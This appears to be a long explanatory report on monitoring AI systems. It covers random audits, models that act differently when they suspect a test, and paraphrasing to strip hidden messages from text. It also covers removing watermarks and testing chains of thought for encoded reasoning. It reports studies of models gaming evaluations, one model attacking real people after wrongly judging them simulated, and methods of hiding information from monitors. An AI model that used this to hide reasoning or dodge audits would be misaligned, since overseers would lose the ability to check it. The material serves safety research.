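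In one of their examples, some applicants get 1 for an honest claim and 2 for a false one, minus a penalty of 4 if an audit exposes the lie. With audit probability p, lying is worth 2 − 4p on average, which is less than 1 when p is above 25%. At exactly 25%, applicants are indifferent, and in the worst case they all lie. Any higher rate deters them, but more audits cost more, so the agency does best by staying just above 25%. In practice, it should leave a margin. Assuming the worst when applicants are indifferent seems reasonable for AI systems, because thousands of copies of one model may all make the same choice.

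Das and colleagues prove that when an agency commits to its audit rates, larger penalties and cheaper audits can only help it. They also find that the agency gains nothing from waiting to see the overall pattern of claims before it sets the rates. The second result assumes, among other things, that no single applicant can noticeably change the pattern. This may not hold for AI systems, since one model can produce every claim.

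An auditor of AI systems should find it easier than a human inspectorate to stick to a fixed audit rate. A computer can randomly pick 2% of actions every day, no matter how clean the record has been, and others can check a log of its draws to confirm that it did. The people who review the chosen actions still need a reason to read them carefully after months of finding nothing.

### Estimating how often violations happen

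A company deciding whether to keep using an AI system may care more about its overall violation rate than about any single violation. Suppose the system takes 10,000 actions, and an auditor checks a random 2% of them, or about 200, and finds three violations. Each violation found counts as 1/0.02 = 50 violations, so the estimated total is 150, or 1.5% of all actions.

To see why this works, let V be 1 if an action is a violation and 0 if it is not, and let B be 1 if the auditor draws it and 0 otherwise. The estimate for one action is VB/ε. Writing E for the average over the draws and over what the system does, and assuming that V and B are independent,

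E[VB/ε] = E[V] · E[B]/ε = E[V] · ε/ε = E[V].

The estimate is therefore unbiased, which means it is correct on average. It does not require knowing why the system violates the rules or assuming that tomorrow's tasks will resemble today's.

A single estimate can still be far off. If an auditor finds three violations in 200 checks, the total number of violations could be anywhere from about 30 to 440, at 95% confidence. If all 200 checks are clean, the auditor can rule out only violation rates above about 1.5%, because a system with that rate would pass all 200 checks about 5% of the time (0.985^200 ≈ 0.05).

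*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes how to get more information from the same number of human checks. An automatic judge first labels every action, and people then check a random sample to correct for the judge's errors. Suppose the judge flags 300 of the 10,000 actions, and people check 200. They find that the judge flagged three harmless actions and missed one violation, a net overcount of two. Multiplying by 50 to cover all 10,000 actions gives an estimated overcount of 100, so the corrected estimate is 200 violations. The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, but a good judge makes it more precise because fewer errors remain to be estimated.

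The auditor can also check risky actions more often. If it checks half of the payments a system makes and 1% of everything else, each violation it finds among the payments counts as two and each violation it finds elsewhere counts as 100. The auditor must fix the probabilities before the audit and draw each action independently. No action can have a probability of zero, because the sample would then contain no information about actions of that kind. *Transport-Safe Evaluation* recommends random human audits as the default wherever there is money for them, with a panel of AI judges as a secondary check.

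### Conduct that depends on the draw

The calculation fails if V and B are not independent. For example, an auditor might check 20% of cases, and the system might correctly predict every audit. The system could then follow the rules in every audited case and violate them in 80% of the others.

| | Cases | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Audited | 200 | 0 |
| Not audited | 800 | 640 |
| Total | 1,000 | 640 |

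The true rate of violations is 64%, but the estimate is 0/0.2 = 0. A larger sample would only make the wrong estimate look more certain. With ten times as many cases, the auditor would have 2,000 clean checks and could claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below 0.15%. Random errors shrink as the sample grows, but this error doesn't, because it has the same cause in every case. Raising the audit rate to 50% would lower the true rate to 40%, since the system would behave well in more cases, but the estimate would still be zero.

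A system that only partly knows which cases are audited can distort the estimate less than one that knows exactly. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) prove in *Blindfold* that the estimate's average error is at most (1 − *p*) × *d*, where *p* is the audit rate and *d*, a number from 0 to 1, measures how well the system can tell audited cases from unaudited ones.

If auditors randomly choose which actions to check only after an AI system has acted, the system cannot base its actions on that choice, as in matching pennies. These audits come too late to stop a harmful action, but they still give a valid estimate of how common such actions are.

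The same dependence also harms the other two aims, catching violations and deterring them. In the example, the auditor catches no violations, however many there are. The audits deter all violations in the cases they cover and none elsewhere, whereas a hidden draw could have deterred violations everywhere.

### Suspecting a test and predicting an audit

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK AI Security Institute's findings. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the institute conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

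A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator examines the model's internal activity during staged scenarios, and a judge then decides whether awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice. The judge found this in 43% of the scenarios for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for the earlier Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic does not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

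A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could complete by taking a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The results are for a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

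None of these figures measures whether a model can predict an audit of its real work. Testers have to invent a situation, and a model may detect signs that it is artificial. An auditor who samples real work adds nothing to the task. If the auditor picks tasks at random after the work is finished, audited and unaudited tasks do not differ in any way the model could have detected, so a model that recognizes every test could still be unable to predict which of its real tasks will be audited.

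Suspicion also seems much rarer in real work. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, a newsletter article about Anthropic's models, reports signs of unspoken suspicion in 16% of safety tests and 26% of coding benchmarks, but in less than 1% of normal use.

Suppose a model violates the rules in 10% of the tasks it believes are real and never in those it suspects are tests. If it suspects 96% of tests, testers will measure a violation rate of only 0.4%. If it also wrongly suspects that 1% of its real tasks are tests, its violation rate in real work is 9.9%. A random audit of real work will find this 9.9% rate on average, because the model's mistaken suspicions are as common in the audited tasks as in the others.

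A mistaken belief about being in a test can cause harm. In July 2026, during a security test at the UK institute, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

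Audits of real work find such behavior only after it has happened, so developers still need to test models before release. UK AISI has built tests that imitate the work of a coding agent inside an AI company. In these tests, models were much less likely to consider whether they were being tested than in an earlier set.

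## Paraphrasing text to remove hidden messages

An AI system can hide a message in harmless-looking text for a reader who knows the code. This is called steganography, and an auditor who reads everything the system writes can still miss the message. One defense is to have a separate model, called a paraphraser, reword the text before it reaches anyone who might know the code.

### The prisoners' problem

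In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners who want to plan an escape but can communicate only through a warden who reads every message. If the warden notices anything in code, both go into solitary confinement, so they have to hide the plan in messages that look innocent. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, explain that Simmons used the story to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors would report facts such as the number of missiles but not their location, and each side had to make sure the other's sensors sent nothing else.

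A passive warden only reads the messages, while an active warden also alters them. Anderson and Petitcolas mention a postal censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram. The reply was "is father dead or deceased?" An active warden can destroy a hidden message without finding it or knowing the code.

According to Anderson and Petitcolas, the warden can block hidden messages completely if the warden understands the communication as well as the prisoners do, and if the meaning of that communication separates cleanly from the details that could have been different. The warden can then replace those details with noise. Otherwise, some of the hidden information usually gets through. For example, if the warden can alter only one word in 20 without making the letters useless, and doesn't know which words matter, a given group of 20 words comes through unaltered about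 36% of the time (0.95^20).

That calculation assumes the prisoners share a secret that tells them where to look. Without one, the warden's job is much easier. In *A square-root law for active wardens*, Li and Craver (2011) found that the number of errors needed to disrupt an unprotected message grows no faster than the square root of the text's length. If the text becomes 100 times as long, the warden needs at most about ten times as many errors, so spreading a message over a longer text makes it more fragile.

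### Paraphrasing as noise

Suppose a text has many places where the wording could carry one hidden bit, a 0 or a 1, and paraphrasing flips each bit independently with probability p. Information theory gives the most information that can get through reliably per place, called the capacity:

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Chance that a bit flips | Capacity per place (bits) | Capacity of 1,000 places (bits) |
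|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 531 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 119 |
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 29 |
| 0.45 | 0.007 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Even at a flip rate of 0.4, a long text can still carry a short hidden message, because the receiver can average out the noise over many places. Only a rate of exactly 0.5 removes all the hidden information. For a flip rate p close to 0.5, the channel's capacity is about 2.9 × (0.5 − p)², so halving the distance to 0.5 cuts the capacity to a quarter.

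Flipping more than half of the hidden message's bits is worse for the defender than flipping exactly half. If the paraphraser flips 90% of them, a receiver who knows this can reverse every bit and get 90% of them right. The paraphraser should therefore choose its words without regard to the original ones, rather than change as many as possible.

Paraphrasing does not strictly need randomness to remove hidden messages. If a telegram hides one bit in the choice between "dead" and "deceased", a censor who always writes "deceased" removes that bit just as well as one who tosses a coin between the two words. Rewriting all texts with the same meaning into one standard form would remove all the information in the wording, without any random choice to keep secret. Real paraphrasers don't fully achieve this because they tend to keep some of the original phrasing and structure.

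### Roger and Greenblatt's experiment

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text helps people monitor the model, but only if it shows the reasoning the model actually used. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) studied the danger of encoded reasoning, in which a model stores reasoning steps in the text in a form that human readers don't understand.

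They first showed that a model can learn to hide information in its wording. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to give political opinions that matched the user's, in cases where working out the user's views took an intermediate step. The model matched them 54% of the time when it answered directly and 80% of the time when it could encode the intermediate result in innocuous wording. Using the same wording at random did not help. In two of the six training runs, the model failed to learn the code properly, even though every training example demonstrated it.

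Models at the time showed no sign of using such codes on their own, so Roger and Greenblatt built some to test the defense.

1. An encoder received a question and a random string of bits, and wrote an answer with the bits hidden in it.
2. A paraphraser rewrote the answer, trying to keep its useful content.
3. A decoder that knew the code read the question and the rewritten answer, and tried to recover the bits.
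4. A judge compared the answers from before and after paraphrasing with a reference answer to see whether hiding or rewriting had lowered their quality.

The questions were 256 varied instructions from AlpacaEval, which leave a lot of freedom in how to answer, and 254 math problems from AQUA-RAT, where the reasoning is more constrained.

In most of the tests, the encoder used GPT-4 and the paraphraser used GPT-3.5 Turbo, chosen because it was weaker. A paraphraser as capable as the encoder might recognize the hidden message and pass it on, so the defender wants one too weak to decode the message but good enough to rewrite the answer. One version of the paraphraser received only the answer, while another also received the question, with instructions to keep only what was relevant to it.

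GPT-4 judged the quality of the answers, which limited both the encoder and the paraphraser. An encoder can hide a lot in a bad answer, but training would tend to eliminate a model that wrote bad answers. Nobody would use a paraphraser that removed hidden messages by turning answers into nonsense. On the mathematics problems, paraphrasing GPT-4's answers lowered their quality only slightly compared with the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. On AlpacaEval, it lowered the performance of both models' answers by 8%.

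Roger and Greenblatt tried six schemes, two of them adapted from text watermarking. Several could hide multiple bits in an answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, almost all of them conveyed fewer than 2 bits per answer, or at most about 3 bits per kilobyte of text (roughly 170 English words). Three bits are enough to pick one of eight options. Only the schemes that damaged the answers most conveyed more than 1 bit.

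In a long chain of thought, a developer could paraphrase each part before the model continues, so that a hidden result would have to survive repeated rewriting. At October 2023 prices, using GPT-3.5 Turbo to paraphrase GPT-4's output added only 5% to the cost of running GPT-4, but about 50% to the waiting time.

### How they measured capacity

To estimate how much information survived, Roger and Greenblatt counted how often the decoder recovered the whole message. If a message has n bits and comes through whole with probability f, their estimate is

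C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

The receiver starts with n bits of uncertainty, and the two subtracted terms are the uncertainty that remains after decoding. The decoded message is correct with probability f. The formula assumes that when it is wrong, the true message is equally likely to be any of the other 2ⁿ − 1.

Suppose a 30-bit message arrives intact 10% of the time. The subtracted terms are then about 0.33 and 27.14, which leaves 2.5 bits. This is a little less than 3 bits, 10% of the message, because the receiver doesn't know which messages arrived intact.

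The formula can badly underestimate a leak because it treats a message with one wrong bit as completely scrambled. If paraphrasing flipped each of the 30 bits independently with probability 1/6, the whole message would survive only 0.4% of the time, and the formula would give about 0.1 bits. The true capacity would be 10.5 bits, which an error-correcting code could exploit. Roger and Greenblatt checked for this with two other estimates based on the errors in individual bits, and the results did not depend much on the method.

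Roger and Greenblatt also looked at messages that are easy to spot but may look like real content to a paraphraser. Suppose the decoder and the paraphraser each notice an n-bit message with probability q, independently of each other. The message gets through if the decoder notices it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the capacity is about nq(1 − q). For n = 30, this is 2.7 bits when q = 0.9 and 7.5 bits when q = 0.5. As an extra defense, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo score how suspicious each answer looked. This ruled out the most blatant messages, but a scheme adjusted to pass the check still got an average of 2 bits through.

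### A measurement with the paraphraser chosen last

With the six schemes tested, 3 bits per kilobyte got past the paraphraser. A better scheme might get more through, just as a better attack can lower a classifier's robust accuracy. Gaussian smoothing comes with certificates, but no theorem limits what can get past a paraphraser, partly because a change that keeps the meaning is much harder to define than a change of limited size.

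Roger and Greenblatt consider their estimate conservative because their encoders and decoders could run arbitrary programs and share secrets set beforehand, which a language model may be unable to do while writing an answer. But they acknowledge that a model trained for a long time by reinforcement learning might find irregularities in language that no human designer would think of. If so, the true capacity could be higher than they measured.

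Roger and Greenblatt assume that the paraphraser is chosen after the encoding scheme, because a developer could finish training the main model and then train a paraphraser to counter whatever code it used. They therefore left out schemes that exploit one paraphraser's weaknesses, such as phrases it happens to leave alone or instructions that make it copy the text, since a developer could train those weaknesses away. However, they did not train a paraphraser. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a short instruction, and an encoder designed against that paraphraser might have done better.

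The advantage would disappear if a developer kept training the main model with a fixed paraphraser. Any hidden information that survived paraphrasing and improved the answers would increase the reward, so training would favor codes that this paraphraser misses. Randomly varying the wording would not prevent this, because training could still produce codes that survive most rewritings, much as attackers found images that survived random resizing.

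### Watermarks, where paraphrasing is the attack

In text watermarking, the adversary is the one who paraphrases. An AI company makes its model slightly favor certain words, selected with a secret key, so that a detector with the key can later recognize the model's text. Someone who wants to pass the text off as human-written can paraphrase it to try to remove the watermark.

A watermark is harder to remove than a longer hidden message because it only has to convey one bit of information, which is whether the text came from the model. Suppose half of all words would be on the secret list by chance, and 60% still are after paraphrasing. A 50-word text would then have 30 listed words instead of 25, which is 1.4 standard deviations above chance and only weak evidence of a watermark. A 300-word text would have 180 instead of 150, which is 3.5 standard deviations above chance and would happen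 by luck less than once in a thousand texts.

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, trained a paraphraser with 11 billion parameters on pairs of English translations of the same foreign novels. They used it on watermarked passages of about 300 tokens, which are words or parts of words. They set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of human-written passages. It recognized all of the original passages from GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, 97.1% after light paraphrasing and 57.2% after the heaviest. They paraphrased each passage only once, but an adversary with access to a detector could keep trying until a version passed. The paraphraser also has to be a different model, since the watermarked model would watermark the paraphrase too.

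### The impossibility argument

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. A watermark is strong if nobody with limited computing power can erase it without making the text significantly worse. The attacker does not need to know the key or even the type of watermark.

The attack makes a small random change, such as replacing a few words, and keeps the new version only if it answers the original request at least as well as the watermarked text did. After many repetitions, the text is practically a random pick from the good answers and no longer depends on where it started. Most good answers must be free of the watermark, since otherwise the detector would constantly flag text that has no watermark. If the detector wrongly flags at most 1% of texts, the final version has about a 99% chance of escaping detection.

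One assumption is that the attacker can judge quality. Zhang and colleagues argue that judging an answer is usually no harder than writing one, and that an attacker could ask the watermarked model to grade the versions. The assumption should become easier to satisfy as models improve.

The other assumption is that the random changes preserve quality reasonably often and that a series of them can reach the whole range of good answers in a practical number of steps. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), which reexamines the theorem, states part of this condition formally as a unique stationary distribution, meaning that the long-run chance of ending at any given text does not depend on the starting text. The assumption fails if there is only one good answer, but then the answer cannot carry a watermark either. A harder case is a long, intricate text that small changes can alter only slowly. The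 theorem still applies if the attacker can wait long enough, but the attack may take too much work to be practical.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three watermarks in news text from Llama 2 7B, a small open model. Average detection scores fell from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 standard deviations above chance to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7. All three final scores were below 1.645, the usual threshold for a detector that wrongly flags 5% of texts. When the attack succeeded, GPT-4 preferred the original text only slightly, by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

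The attack can change the meaning of the text. A student hiding the use of AI, for example, needs an essay that would get the same grade, but it can make different points. A paraphraser that cleans a chain of thought has less freedom, because the model's next steps depend on what the text says. The paraphraser may also be unable to judge the quality of a stronger model's reasoning. The theorem therefore counts against watermarks, but it does not show that a weak paraphraser can remove every hidden message from useful reasoning.

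### Watermarks in 2026

Paraphrasing still works well against watermarks that depend on individual word choices. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a new watermark for models that send each word through different parts of the network. A 7-billion-parameter paraphraser reduced detection to 34.9% for one model and 57.0% for another, while the detector flagged at most 1.1% of unwatermarked texts. *CORE-BREW* (2026), which proposes a watermark designed to withstand moderate editing, states that aggressive rewriting can eventually destroy most watermarks of this kind, including its own.

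Removing a watermark usually makes the text worse. *Vaporizer* (2026) tested attacks on several recent watermarks and found that every successful removal damaged the text's meaning, readability or grammar. That may discourage people who need polished text, but not spammers.

Newer watermarks depend on the meaning of sentences or passages rather than on single words, and they survive paraphrasing better. In *PASA* (2026), after a language model made local changes to the texts, the paper's own watermark was still detectable in 93.0% of them, compared with 73.5% and 33.0% for two others, with 1% false alarms. The paper also reports that full paraphrasing sharply reduced detection of word-based watermarks. In *SAMark* (2026), the detection rate for the paper's watermark was 5.4 percentage points lower under a severe attack than under a milder one, while the rate for an older watermark was 21.8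 points lower. These tests use paraphrasers that try to keep the meaning, so they provide little evidence about the attack by Zhang and colleagues, which may replace one good answer with another.

European rules now call for this kind of robustness. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes a voluntary code for meeting the AI Act's transparency obligations, with a start date of 2 August 2026. Under the code, marks should survive ordinary processing, including paraphrasing, and deliberate attempts to remove them, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). The law firm Freshfields explains that providers generally have to combine at least two machine-readable marks when no single one is good enough, but that one is enough for free-form text because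 it can't carry metadata. A watermark may therefore be the only mark on AI-written text, and current results suggest that a determined person can often remove it.

### Information carried by the meaning

Rewriting that keeps a text's meaning also keeps any information that the meaning carries. If a writer can choose among eight equally acceptable answers that differ in meaning, the choice can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits past even a perfect paraphraser. *On Public-Key Steganography in the Presence of an Active Warden* (Craver, 1998) calls a channel "supraliminal" if the warden can read its contents but can't modify them. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) found that information carried by the content of a model's reasoning often survives standard paraphrasing. Telling the paraphraser what kind of content to flatten reduced the share of messages recovered whole by 58 to 72 percentage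 points, but some were still recovered whole.

The same limit helps people who want to trace text. Krishna and colleagues proposed that AI companies store everything their models write and search the collection for passages with a similar meaning. In a database of 15 million passages, this method found 97.3% of paraphrases of text based on books and 80.4% of those based on Wikipedia, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The method needs no watermark, but the company has to keep a record of its users' outputs. *SemTrace* (2026) protects documents by tying the watermark to factual claims, so a paraphrase that keeps the facts also keeps the watermark.

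A defender who wants to remove more than the wording has to decide which parts of the meaning are unnecessary. Roger and Greenblatt's second paraphraser simply dropped whatever was irrelevant to the question. They also suggest penalizing the main model for unusual choices that a paraphraser can't easily replace. For example, a paraphraser may flag the order of two steps in a program as a possible hidden message but be unable to determine whether the program would still work with the steps swapped. Such judgments get harder as the main model becomes more capable than the paraphraser.

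At the extreme, the defender could discard the text and have the weaker model reason from scratch. That would remove nearly everything hidden in the reasoning, but also the benefit of using a stronger model. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage when it paraphrased GPT-4's reasoning. It did worse when it wrote new reasoning with only GPT-4's final answer as a hint.

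## Testing reasoning models by paraphrasing their chain of thought

Paraphrasing can also test whether a model relies on more than the meaning of its chain of thought. Suppose a model starts a bulleted list when an intermediate result is even and a numbered list when it is odd, then later uses the list's format to recall which it was. A paraphraser that always writes bulleted lists erases this information, so the model should make more mistakes. If rewording the chain of thought does not lower the model's scores, the model probably uses only the meaning that the paraphraser kept.

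The result matters to anyone who wants to rely on reading a model's reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) outlines a two-part argument that such a model is safe. The developer first shows that the model cannot carry out some dangerous task without writing down its reasoning, then monitors that reasoning for signs of the task. A model that reasoned in a code the monitor can't read could satisfy both conditions and still carry out the task.

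A paraphrase test measures how the wording of a chain of thought affects the model's performance. Inspecting the text for oddities does not settle whether it contains a code. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that strange wording can be a harmless by-product of training, and that a code can look entirely normal.

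### An early test with partial paraphrases

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) reworded the beginning of a model's chain of thought, let the model continue from there, and recorded how often it reached the same answer as before. They repeated this, rewording more of the reasoning each time.

If the model relied on a code, paraphrasing only the first part of its chain of thought would corrupt the hidden message, and the model would have to redo the lost reasoning. The share of answers that match the original should then stay flat or fall as the paraphrase gets longer. Without a code, the share should rise, because a longer paraphrase contains more of the steps that led to the original answer.

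For most tasks, the share rose smoothly, but for AQuA (algebra problems) and LogiQA (logic questions), the curve for six-step reasoning was slightly flatter at the start. Lanham and colleagues concluded that any encoded reasoning there was not an important source of accuracy. Current reasoning models write much longer chains of thought and learn to do so through reinforcement learning, which gives them more opportunity to develop a code.

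### Training on paraphrased reasoning

In 2025 Roger, who had earlier worked with Greenblatt on paraphrasing as a defense, ran a version of the test for reasoning models.

1. Roger collected 10,000 chains of thought in which an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a copy saved during training, had solved mathematics problems correctly.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reworded them. It had instructions to standardize the style, and some randomness in its choice of words.
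3. Roger trained one copy of the base model, the version from before reinforcement learning, on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases.
4. Both copies then solved problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, writing their own reasoning with no paraphraser involved.

If the original reasoning contains a useful code, only the first copy can learn it, so that copy should score higher. The paraphraser made about a tenth of the texts at least 25% longer or shorter. Roger dropped those texts from both sets because the change in length could have affected the comparison.

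The copy trained on paraphrases scored only about 1.4 percentage points lower, while removing the reasoning lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. A smaller model trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering did no better than one that answered at once, so the benefit came from the reasoning's content, not just from the extra computation that longer text allows.

Roger also trained four weaker base models. They scored much lower, but again it made little difference whether they learned from originals or paraphrases. Paraphrasing the reasoning in separate pieces gave slightly worse results, and the shortfall looked a little smaller than it was because Roger did not filter those texts by length. In another trial, deleting a random 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more. The loss was about the same for originals and paraphrases, but Roger considers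 this evidence ambiguous because deleting words also damages ordinary reasoning.

Paraphrasing errors, rather than a hidden code, may explain the small gap in the main experiment. In one example, the model correctly calculated that the cosecant of 330° is −2, then paused to double-check. The paraphraser replaced the pause with "This is wrong." Training on such mistakes could lower a model's score even if the original text had no hidden content.

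### The test in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes the same test with 11,000 chains of thought on mathematics. The paraphraser was Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions that made it copy long passages less often than Roger's had. The two trained copies made 16 attempts at each question from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and had very similar accuracy. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses from its reasoning on mathematics.

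The chains of thought came from an earlier checkpoint, but Anthropic expects the same result for the finished model because most of the reinforcement learning was already complete and a code would probably emerge gradually. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a similar result for Claude Mythos Preview, using 9,000 chains of thought and an internal mathematics benchmark. That month, Anwar and colleagues wrote that no other leading developer had published an evaluation meant to rule out encoded reasoning.

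Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* uses the Opus 4.6 result to argue that the model has little ability to plan sabotage in secret. If the model leaves important information out of its written reasoning, it can't use that information in a long series of written steps. It has to do the work inside the network each time it produces a word, which severely limits how complicated the work can be. Meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" does help Opus 4.6 slightly, apparently because the network can do some useful computation while processing it. Anthropic considers this much less dangerous because these computations run in parallel and can hardly build on one another.

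The test covered only mathematics. Anthropic expects the result to apply more widely because mathematics is among the areas of training where encoded reasoning should help most. This argument is reasonable for codes that improve a model's performance, but weaker for a code that a model would use only when it had something to hide, since a mathematics problem gives it no reason to hide anything.

A model can also leave information out of its reasoning instead of encoding it. In a test where models had to complete a harmful side task without arousing suspicion, Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for the earlier Opus 4.5. Anthropic also warns that Mythos Preview's reasoning may omit what a monitor needs to know, even if nothing in it is encoded.

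The argument also depends on how Anthropic trained the model. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good can teach it to hide things. According to the system card, a technical error let Opus 4.6's reasoning affect its reward in less than 0.01% of training episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic later disclosed an error that affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward. The paraphrase test still measures the outcome directly, but the model may have had more incentive to hide its reasoning than Anthropic first assumed.

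Newer models may differ from the ones Anthropic tested. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than earlier models'. It also ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning. Both traits are reasons not to rely on results from earlier models, though neither shows that the newer models use a code.

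### What a small gap can hide

Anwar and colleagues object that any result of Roger's test is hard to interpret. Suppose readable reasoning gives a model 80% accuracy and a code would add another 10 points. The same gap between the two trained copies can then have several causes.

| Situation | Trained on originals | Trained on paraphrases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| A code that the paraphraser removes | 90% | 80% | 10 |
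| A code that survives paraphrasing | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| A code that the base model fails to learn | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| No code, but the paraphraser drops useful steps | 80% | 75% | 5 |

Three of the five situations produce no gap, but only one of those three is reassuring. For example, a code would survive if the paraphraser always swapped bulleted and numbered lists, because the second copy could learn the reversed code. Roger's paraphraser partly avoided this by standardizing some aspects of style and randomizing others.

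The code may also be too hard for the base model to learn from several thousand examples. If the original reasoning model did much better than the copy trained on its own reasoning, that would hint at this problem, although reinforcement learning could also have given the original other advantages.

Roger acknowledges that some of a code may survive paraphrasing, but argues that the measured gap still limits how much the code could help. If paraphrasing removes a share s of the code's benefit B, the gap is G = sB, so B = G/s. Roger would be very surprised if paraphrasing broke less than 20% of the links between wording and hidden meaning. If s is at least 0.2, the benefit is at most five times the gap, or about 5 × 1.4 = 7 points, which is small compared with the 50 points or more that the model gains from reasoning.

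The limit depends heavily on the size of the gap. A gap of 5 points would allow a code worth up to 25 points, about half of the 50 points that reasoning adds, and Roger would find that very concerning. Roger also notes that a few readable steps may account for most of the 50 points. A code could then carry a larger share of the reasoning than its effect on the score suggests.

The formula also assumes that breaking a fifth of the links removes at least a fifth of the benefit, which may not hold if the code has built-in repetition. Suppose the model stores each hidden bit in five places, and the paraphraser replaces the wording at each place with a random choice 20% of the time. Half of those choices match the original, so each place is wrong 10% of the time. A reader who takes the majority of the five gets the bit wrong less than 1% of the time, so nearly all the benefit survives. Repetition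 averages out the paraphraser's randomness, just as repeated measurements average out random delays.

Chance adds further uncertainty because Roger's scores are based on 1,500 samples. If each copy was right about 90% of the time, the margin of error on the difference between them was about 2 points. The results would then be compatible with a true gap of 3.4 points, which would raise the limit from 7 points to 17.

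### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues propose giving the same text to two models and comparing how much it helps each, instead of comparing two versions of the text. The receiver is the model suspected of using a code, and it reads its own chain of thought. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't have the code. If the text contains something only the receiver can decode, it should help the receiver more.

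Let U be a reader's average score on some task, such as its accuracy. The usable information in a chain of thought Z is the improvement that comes from reading it:

I = U(with Z) − U(without Z).

In theory, U is the best score that any reader of that kind could achieve. In practice, Anwar and colleagues prompt both models to answer immediately, without further reasoning. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two improvements, and dividing it by the receiver's improvement gives the normalized gap:

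Δ = I(receiver) − I(sentinel),

Δ/I(receiver) = 1 − I(sentinel)/I(receiver).

A normalized gap of 0 means that the text helps both readers equally. A gap of 1 means that it helps only the receiver.

They tried this on models they had trained to track a coin through a series of flips. The first model reasoned in plain words. The second wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and the third could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails. Reading its own reasoning raised the third model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. With the second model as the sentinel, the same text raised accuracy by 37 points, so the normalized gap was 1 − 37/52 ≈ 0.29. With the first model as the sentinel, the gap was 0.92.

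In a more realistic test, they trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while it solved programming problems and added a backdoor, a hidden function that a secret input triggers. The models then tried to recover the secret input from the reasoning. As the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000, GPT-4.1's advantage over the sentinels grew steadily.

This method can detect a code that survives paraphrasing, and it doesn't require a base model to learn the code. But finding no gap doesn't prove that there is no code, because the result depends on the task. Anwar and colleagues used Rot13, a simple cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet and leaves numbers unchanged. On questions that could be answered from the numbers, the gap was close to zero. When the task was to tell whether the text mentioned being evaluated, the gap rose sharply as they encoded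 more of the words. An auditor who chose only the first task would have missed the hidden content. A model that recognized the test could also hide its advantage by doing badly on purpose.

Choosing the sentinel is difficult too. A weak sentinel may fail to follow ordinary reasoning, which looks like evidence of a code. A sentinel closely related to the receiver may partly decipher the code, which makes the gap too small. In the cipher experiment, sentinels based on GPT-4.1 produced smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5, possibly for this reason.

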